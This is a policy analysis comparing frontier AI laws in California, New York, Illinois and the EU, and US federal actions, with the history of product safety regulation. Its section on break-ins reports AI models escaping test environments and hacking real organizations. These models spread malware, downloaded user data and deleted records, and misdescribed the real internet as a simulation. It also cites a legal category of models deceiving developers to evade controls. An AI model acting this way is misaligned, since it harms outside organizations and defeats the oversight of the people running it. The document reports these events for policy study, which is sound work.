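Among approaches ranging from lawsuits to approval, these laws are closest to self-certification. A car-seat maker also decides whether its product complies, and the government checks later. But NHTSA wrote the standard that every car-seat maker has to meet, while an AI developer writes its own, and the state penalizes it for breaking its promises or misleading the public about them.

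Like the 1906 drug law, the state AI laws let companies set their own standard and punish them for missing it. But they also require a large developer to look for the danger and publish what it finds, which Massengill never had to do with its elixir.

They also excuse fewer sincere mistakes than the Sherley Amendment, which protected sellers who believed their own claims. Illinois law excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

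California chose disclosure deliberately. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He then asked a group of experts for an alternative, and their report set out the approach behind SB 53. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with a dozen coauthors for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, serious harm may come first. A disclosure law lets the companies, which know the most, design their own precautions while the state collects evidence for later rules. (One of the coauthors has since joined the California office that receives the companies' reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

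John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as requiring disclosure rather than limiting what models can do.

The argument is reasonable and fits the history of product safety fairly well, since most national injury records came from laws that Congress passed before it had good data. But the TREAD Act was also mainly a disclosure law, and NHTSA had early signs of GM's faulty ignition switch in its files for years. The California reports will help only if someone in the state government can read them critically and has some power to act on them. Ziosi and colleagues would probably agree, since they write that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

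### How the three laws differ

The main differences are in timing, audits and fines. The table draws on KPMG's comparison and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (frameworks and audits a year later) |
| State office in charge | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
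| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit of compliance | None | None | Every year |
| Largest fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

New York's governor signed the state's law, the RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. KPMG notes that the final version differs substantially from the one the legislature first passed, because the governor negotiated changes to align it with California's law.

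Illinois added an annual audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside firm to check whether it has complied with the Act. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The public and the state then get a redacted copy.

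The Illinois audit is weaker than the testing that children's products go through. A laboratory tests a crib design before the first one goes on sale, whereas an Illinois auditor examines the company once a year, possibly months after a model came out. The auditor also checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the model is safe. The Illinois Act requires "demonstrated competence" but sets up no accreditation like the CPSC's. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

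The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer counts as "large" at $500 million in annual revenue, which is about $1.4 million a day. On Shavell's reasoning, if the state catches every violation, a $1 million fine deters a company only from skipping precautions that cost less than $1 million. If the state catches half, that limit falls to $500,000. One careless release could involve several violations, so the total might be higher, and bad publicity could cost far more. Still, the $1 million cap is closer to the $400,000 limit in the 1966 car safety law than to the $105 million limit Congress set in 2015, after GM's faulty ignition switches.

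The Illinois Act does not let individuals sue for violations of the Act, but like the 1966 car law, it leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. Someone injured by a model can still bring an ordinary tort claim and might cite the company's own framework against it.

On November 18, 2026, Newsom proposed going much further. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that his plan would set baseline safety standards, require third-party oversight, give the state emergency power to shut AI systems down, and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems. The standards would be the first in any of the three states that developers did not write for themselves. The plan is only a proposal, and its effect would depend mostly on the details of the standards.

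### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes similar duties but has much stronger enforcement. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documents and publishing a summary of their training data.

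A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Before releasing a model that poses systemic risk, companies that have signed the code prepare a safety report and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it still has to obey the Act. The arrangement is a little like the American drug law of 1938, which also required a filing before sale but made companies wait at least 60 days. The European arrangement has no waiting period.

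The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the EU AI Act gave the Commission power to enforce them a year later. The AI Office can now demand documents and test a model itself, if necessary using the source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can tell the company to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, roughly 200 times the largest fine for a repeat violation in Illinois. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, much as Congress gave older medicines extra time in 1962.

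Europe's system resembles the American one for cars. Both impose duties from the first sale and give regulators strong power to act afterwards. Unlike the car rules, the Act itself sets no test result that a model must reach. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging, in American states and abroad, that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

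### What Washington asks for

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without replacing them. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a national policy on AI and opposes state laws that the administration considers excessive. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court victory or an act of Congress to block one. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework. In its August update, KPMG considered it unclear whether the administration would challenge the three frontier laws.

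The administration has also set up voluntary reviews before release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before they come out, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* (2026). He had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Agencies had until August 1 to design the process (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The order expressly creates no licensing, permit or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

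By September the pressure had grown because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On September 29 Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

The AI accord has four voluntary steps. The companies agreed to build "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and form a committee of each company's board to study the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking into or accessing other systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord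 with tech executives on safety controls*, 2026).

A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee it. The companies already took some of the steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on companies to police themselves. His colleague Shri Narayanan was more positive and thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate.

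The AI companies' accord is a somewhat better offer than the industry-run safety board that Ford's John Bugas proposed to Congress in 1966, because it includes outside auditors and a written acknowledgment that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. But Bugas was trying to prevent a bill that Congress was about to pass, while the AI companies made their promises to a president who said the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology. Also that day, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have required 45 days of access to a model before its release.

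### Can any official body refuse a release?

Three official bodies test frontier models or can demand to, and none of them has to approve a model before the public gets it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models before release under voluntary agreements, mainly to see whether they could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency that mostly writes measurement standards. The Biden administration set up the testing program. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models.

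The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute began without statutory powers and tests models that companies agree to share. Its influence comes from its expertise, and companies that refused to cooperate would have to explain why. Davis Wright Tremaine credits the British and European bodies with "direct oversight" of frontier models, which is fair for Europe but overstates the British institute's role.

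Of the three, only the European AI Office has legal force behind it, but a company can still release a model first and deal with the regulator afterwards. The table compares the rules for frontier models with the types of control used for other products.

| Type of control | Nearest equivalent for frontier models | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawsuits | Ordinary tort claims | Available |
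| Recall | EU power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Available since August 2026 |
| Recall | Newsom's emergency shutdown power | Proposed |
| Voluntary standard | The September accord, CAISI's testing agreements and the EU code of practice | In use, without penalties for staying out |
| Self-certification | State laws on frameworks and transparency reports | In force in California |
| Third-party testing | Illinois's yearly audit, which covers the company and not each model | Starts in 2028 |
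| Premarket approval | None | Under discussion in the Senate |

CAISI's tests could become more important than their legal status suggests, much as the GSA's purchasing requirements became the basis of the first car standards. If Congress requires tests of AI models, CAISI's methods are the obvious ones to copy.

### The dispute over preemption

The states say they acted because Congress would not. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president should be passing something similar but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The bill had support from both parties, passing the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

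Opponents of state regulation warn about a patchwork of 50 different laws. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this case in October in response to Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for federal AI rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he argues that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it displaces state laws.

So far, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois differ little. They use the same definitions and require nearly the same documents. Latham & Watkins told clients that a company already complying in California and New York would not need to spend significantly more on Illinois until the audits approach. Davis Wright Tremaine goes further in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), saying that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their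 best models in those states and everywhere else.

The states have also allowed for federal rules. Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the state one if the federal rule is at least as strict about incident reports, covers the same risks and requires equivalent audits.

The argument for federal preemption will get stronger if state laws diverge. Newsom's proposal would widen the differences, and lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts have their own bills. But a federal law that only displaced state rules would leave the country with less regulation than it has now, so the main question is what Congress would offer in exchange. In 2008, Congress gave toy makers a single national rule only together with strict lead limits and outside testing.

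### Bills in Congress, and what changes in January

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026 that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress passed such a bill in 2027 and it covered Illinois's audits, which are due to begin in 2028, the first audit could not happen before 2030. On November 19, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July.

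Senators have also discussed two stronger ideas, a duty of care and a power to block releases. Under a duty of care, a company must take reasonable precautions and can be sued if it doesn't. This is flexible and doesn't require Congress to know which precautions are best. But a company can't be sure in advance what a judge will consider reasonable, and the case usually comes after the harm. The 1966 Act required car standards to be objective partly to avoid this uncertainty.

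A power to block releases would come closest to the FDA's power over drugs. How close depends on whether developers could release a model if officials did not object in time, as drug makers could under the 1938 law, or would need approval first, as drug makers have since 1962. If the Senate gave an agency only the power to object, an understaffed office would let most models through, and a 45-day limit would give it even less time than Frances Kelsey had for each review of thalidomide. Requiring approval would protect the public better if the agency were slow or underfunded, but every delay would hold up useful models as well as dangerous ones.

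Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must still survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a strict law would need many Republican votes or Trump's consent.

The new majority can do some things without the president's support. It can block a bill that preempts state laws and offers little in return, which removes one of the main threats to California's approach. It will also choose the committee chairs, who can call company executives to testify in public, as Ribicoff did with GM's president. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, which wrote the mandatory deadlines into the 1966 car safety bill. Congress can also attach AI provisions to spending or defense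 bills that a president is reluctant to veto, as it tied new FDA powers to the renewal of the agency's fees in 2007.

The 2007 FDA law is also a useful political precedent. George W. Bush, a Republican president who generally disliked new regulation, signed both it and the toy safety law after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2006 midterms. But the toy bill passed almost unanimously, with much of the industry behind it. A frontier AI bill would need similar support, and whether it gets any may depend on what the companies ask for.

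### Why would an AI company ask for regulation?

OpenAI has asked for mandatory federal rules, and it may have the same reasons toy makers had when they did so in 2007.

One reason manufacturers wanted safety rules was that less careful competitors were undercutting them. An AI developer that delays a release for safety reasons has the same problem, because its rivals may not wait. The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. A rule that bound every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of such decisions. A company with this motive would want a strict rule as long as its competitors had to obey it too.

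The toy makers also feared lawsuits, tougher state laws and stricter rules from Democrats. The AI industry faces all three in December 2026. A company with these motives would want a federal law that overrode state laws and limited its liability, and would care much less about how strict the rule was. A federal standard can block lawsuits even if the law doesn't explicitly limit liability, as happened in the Honda airbag case.

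Critics often argue that big companies like regulation because small rivals can't afford it. This was a danger with toys, where a $500 test could ruin a small workshop. It is less of a problem with the state AI laws, because their heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. The objection would be stronger against a federal law without such a threshold.

Companies can also seek influence where there is no law. According to The Straits Times, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump committee whose biggest donors also included other people who run or invest in AI companies. The accord Brockman signed for OpenAI committed the company to much less than a statute would.

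OpenAI's motives probably matter less than the terms it would accept. It would be giving up much more than the car or toy makers did if it supported a federal law that let states keep their own rules until the federal ones took effect and gave an agency the power to block a release.

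## Do frontier models have the events, records and outside pressure that changed earlier laws?

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. In September a researcher quit one of those companies with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and in October more families sued over deaths they blamed on a chatbot. So there have now been alarming events involving frontier models. But only the lawsuits involve deaths or injuries, and they concern a danger that the frontier AI laws do not cover.

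### Break-ins during tests

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On July 30, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. It found a fourth case in August. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

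Anthropic has published the details of its own four cases, which all happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside firm. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

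The victims were organizations, so newspapers had no equivalent of the photograph that changed how they covered the elixir. The product was easier to identify because Anthropic named the models, although they were running without the safeguards on the versions it sells. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off from the internet as intended. A rule requiring that would be a partial remedy, and it would be fairly easy to write and to check compliance with. Anthropic also says that Claude should behave properly even when such barriers fail, which is much harder to turn into a rule.

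A rule requiring tests to be isolated would apply before any rule about release. The break-ins happened at the stage that corresponds to a drug's trials. Thalidomide also reached American patients during trials, through the exemption for investigational drugs, so Congress had to tighten that exemption as well as create premarket approval.

The legal response to the break-ins has so far consisted of requests, plans and promises. OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations he released in November would require verified measures to contain risks and independent testing at every stage from training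 to deployment, including the stage at which the break-ins occurred. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The federal government had already reacted to an event with no victims. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing them only after they had been "proven safe". The order issued in June made the review voluntary. On June 12, however, the government issued a binding export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from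 using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The directive was based on national security rather than on any injury.

### A resignation

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he had resigned partly because the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The following Monday, AI-related shares fell worldwide after the leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, reports both events.

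Nobody was harmed, so the resignation isn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It is closer to GM's investigation of Nader, a symbol that made an existing worry easier to report. But when the GM scandal broke, Congress was considering a car safety bill and the GSA had a list of features to put in the standards. Coxon was warning about models that do not exist yet, and there was no comparable list for them.

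Senators were discussing a bill within days, though the talks may well have started before he resigned. The bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their models. Negotiators also considered giving federal courts a role if the government wanted to block a release. If officials had to persuade a judge first, they would be in a position like the FDA's before 1938, when the agency had to make a case against a drug to get it off the market. President Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign such a bill.

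### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, treating the app as a product for the claims about its design and declining at that stage to rule that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

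In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI denied responsibility that November. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

Other suits have followed. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that the mother blames the chatbot's design. In October the legal group Tech Justice Law filed three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another family sued OpenAI over the death of a woman with epilepsy, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing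 her seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The epilepsy case may be easier to prove than the others, because the danger of stopping an epilepsy drug is well known and a chat leaves a written record. Suicide usually has several causes, so a jury would have to decide how much the chatbot contributed. The harm from the elixir in 1937 was easier to trace because chemists could test it.

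Still, these deaths come closest to the earlier cases. The victims are identifiable, some were children, and millions of families use the product. The parents have become campaigners, as Danny Keysar's did. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and Garcia supported a California bill on companion chatbots that became law the following month. The law, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue.

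California adopted SB 243, a design mandate, about a year after Garcia filed her suit. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that other states are also scrutinizing how chatbots treat children while Congress has stalled, and that legislators have moved from broad AI bills to narrower ones.

The deaths have had much less effect on the frontier AI laws, which deal with catastrophes and not with deaths that happen one at a time. Lawmakers have set rules for what a product must do where the danger has visible victims, but where it has none they have set rules for what a company must publish. This is roughly what the history of cribs and medicines would suggest.

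### What developers must report, and who gets to see it

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of incident count:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage)
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
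- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

The state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet this threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A suicide after conversations with a chatbot would probably not meet it either, because nobody has lost control of the model in the sense the law intends. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill would have required reports of some incidents, including a model acting on its own, that raised the risk of serious harm without injuring anyone.

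Europe's code of practice applies at a lower threshold. The table is based on the text of SB 53 and a guide for AI company staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), *Frontier AI safety regulations*.

| Rule | What happened | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
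| New York, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines in SB 53 start on the day the developer discovers an incident, so they depend on how hard the developer looks for incidents. Anthropic's fourth case dates from January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, while gathering records for an outside investigator.

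First accounts can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that the internet they had reached was a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real, and it called their behavior misaligned. SB 53 allows a developer to correct its first report but does not require it to. The EU code requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, then a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after it is resolved.

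The public sees very little of this. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but even then companies' trade secrets may be blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of incidents, without names, and the first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It could be close to empty, since the best-known break-in did not count. If it includes incidents, officials may prefer to describe them vaguely, because the law covers so few companies that specific details might identify one.

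Members of the public can also send in reports, but the office must review only those from developers. On SaferProducts.gov, by contrast, the CPSC must publish most complaints within weeks. SB 53's reporting system is closer to the early warning data that carmakers give NHTSA, except that carmakers report every three months whether or not there has been a major incident. The nearest equivalent to those quarterly reports in SB 53 is a regular summary of the risks from a large developer's internal use of its own models, which is also confidential.

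Confidential reports can still be useful if enough officials read them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York share its reports securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

### Counting incidents from the news

Since the official records are closed, researchers mostly use collections of news stories. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs one of these, the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a link to a report of harm or near harm involving an AI system. Editors check it and group all reports about the same event under a single number. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

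The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, uses software to collect incidents. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans news from around the world for articles about AI causing harm or plausibly threatening to, and groups those that seem to describe the same event. This produces thousands of entries, many more than the volunteers' database. The gap comes more from the difference in methods than from AI itself, because software finds stories that nobody would have submitted and may also split one event into several.

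Neither collection records how many people use AI, so neither gives a rate of incidents per user. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. If all the incidents in the database had involved ChatGPT, a 56% rise would mean that incidents per user had fallen by almost half. But many involved faked videos, self-driving cars or other systems, so the true rate can't be calculated this way. The incident counts are also unreliable, because an event is included only if a journalist hears of it, and a lawsuit makes that far more likely. No news archive could have included Anthropic's break-ins before the company announced them.

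Reports of suicides among chatbot users are hard to interpret without the number of users and the usual suicide rate. At the American rate of about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, about 14,000 of every 100 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A few dozen lawsuits cannot show whether the actual number is higher or lower. The FDA faced the same problem with reports of bleeding in patients taking dabigatran, and addressed it by comparing patients on that drug with patients on another.

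AI developers could do something similar because they hold the records. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companion chatbot operators to tell California each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those figures won't measure whether the referrals helped, but they will cover every operator, not only those in the news.

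Even a developer's own incident rate depends on which runs it counts. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The company later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found nothing as serious beyond the same four incidents, which involved seven runs. That is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower. The more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had been told to attack something and had a live internet connection. That number is presumably much smaller than either total, so the rate would be much higher.

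### Evaluators, insurers and lawyers

Independent evaluators come closest to the role that the Cornell crash researchers played for cars. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how far developers can control them, has an agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, to investigate the four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period in question and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The Cornell team worked from crash reports and had no such access to the car companies.

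But METR has this access because Anthropic agreed to it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can buy a car and crash it without the carmaker's permission. An evaluator can buy access to a released model, but not to the version without safeguards or to the records of its training. Legislators in New York and California considered making outside evaluation mandatory but dropped the requirement, according to CSIS. The EU code, however, calls for companies to bring in independent evaluators, unless a new model is about as safe as an earlier one, and recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days before release.

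Independence doesn't guarantee that an evaluator is careful. Anthropic's first three incidents began in the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation partner. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during tests for which the institute had deliberately given it access.

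Insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting what they cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, wrote optional clauses for use from January 2026 that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked regulators to approve exclusions of their own. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one developer's mistake. But Munich Re sells cover for AI that performs worse than promised, and a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a safety standard for AI agents and ties its insurance to it.

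That start-up could one day do for AI what the highway institute's crash ratings did for cars. For now, insurers have little data for pricing these risks, because they set prices from past claims and the catastrophes that the frontier laws address have never happened. Excluding a risk from coverage also puts pressure on a developer only if its customers then refuse to buy.

Injury lawyers have been the most effective outsiders so far. They filed the chatbot cases without waiting for regulators, and a trial could bring out internal documents that no reporting law requires companies to disclose. They face the same limits that appeared with Firestone's tires, since the terms of the Garcia settlement are private and the lawyers take cases with an injured client. If a model gets into a company's database, the company may prefer a private payment to a public lawsuit.

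### Whistleblowers and campaigners

SB 53 bars developers from punishing some employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates.

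SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluators get no protection, and that the danger must meet the same threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. "Illusion" seems too strong, however, because Kodama and Chen explain that an older California law protects every employee in the state who reports a breach of the law to the government, including a breach of a company's own safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding.

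Neither law does much to help someone who wants to warn the public, as Coxon did, because they protect only reports made to officials or inside the company. David Graham, the FDA scientist who spoke out about Vioxx, could testify to a Senate committee about a particular drug. An AI researcher worried about next year's model has not exposed a violation and may have nothing that an attorney general could act on.

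AI safety campaigners are better organized than toy safety campaigners were before 2007. Encode, a group founded by young activists, co-sponsored SB 53, and safety advocates backed Newsom's November proposals. But their opponents also have much more money than the apple growers and patent medicine sellers who fought regulation in the 1930s. A network of political committees called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, including funds from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, to support candidates who favor lighter regulation.

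### Should lawmakers wait for harm?

The product safety laws in this history were all written after people had died. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, argues that lawmakers should not wait for deaths before acting on some dangers. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous harm. If the people who fear the worst from AI are right, the report warns, the consequences of doing nothing now would be extremely serious.

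Two hypothetical hazards can cause the same number of expected deaths but leave very different records. One kills 10 people every year, and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people at once, so both cause 10 expected deaths a year. After five years, the first has killed 50 people, and a regulator with decent records will have noticed. The second has a 99.5% chance of having killed no one, and when it does happen, 10,000 people die before regulators can learn from it. Waiting worked tolerably for cribs because each crib could kill only one child at a time. The threat of lawsuits would not solve this problem, since the damages from such a large harm could exceed what even a big company can pay.

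The same example can also support an argument against early rules. Five years without an event are almost equally likely whether the yearly chance is one in 1,000 or one in a million. At one in a million, the expected toll is one death per century, and a costly rule would be mostly waste. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for letting rules develop from demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. Rules written too early can also target the wrong thing. According to CSIS, the European Union had to scramble to rework its AI Act for generative models after ChatGPT appeared.

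This objection is strongest against detailed design standards, but it is weak against requiring developers to investigate and report what they find, since that is how anyone would learn which probability is right. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues expect incidents like the break-ins to become more frequent and more serious, and they want California to make sure it hears enough about them. Near misses are especially useful for learning about hazards that are too rare or too large to learn about from deaths.

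That makes SB 53's reporting threshold hard to defend, because incident reports would help both people who want evidence of a risk before regulating it and people who want early warning of a catastrophe. On a plain reading of the law, a developer could lose control of a model that then caused $900 million of damage and not have to tell the state, as long as nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

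## Could rules set before release work for a frontier model?

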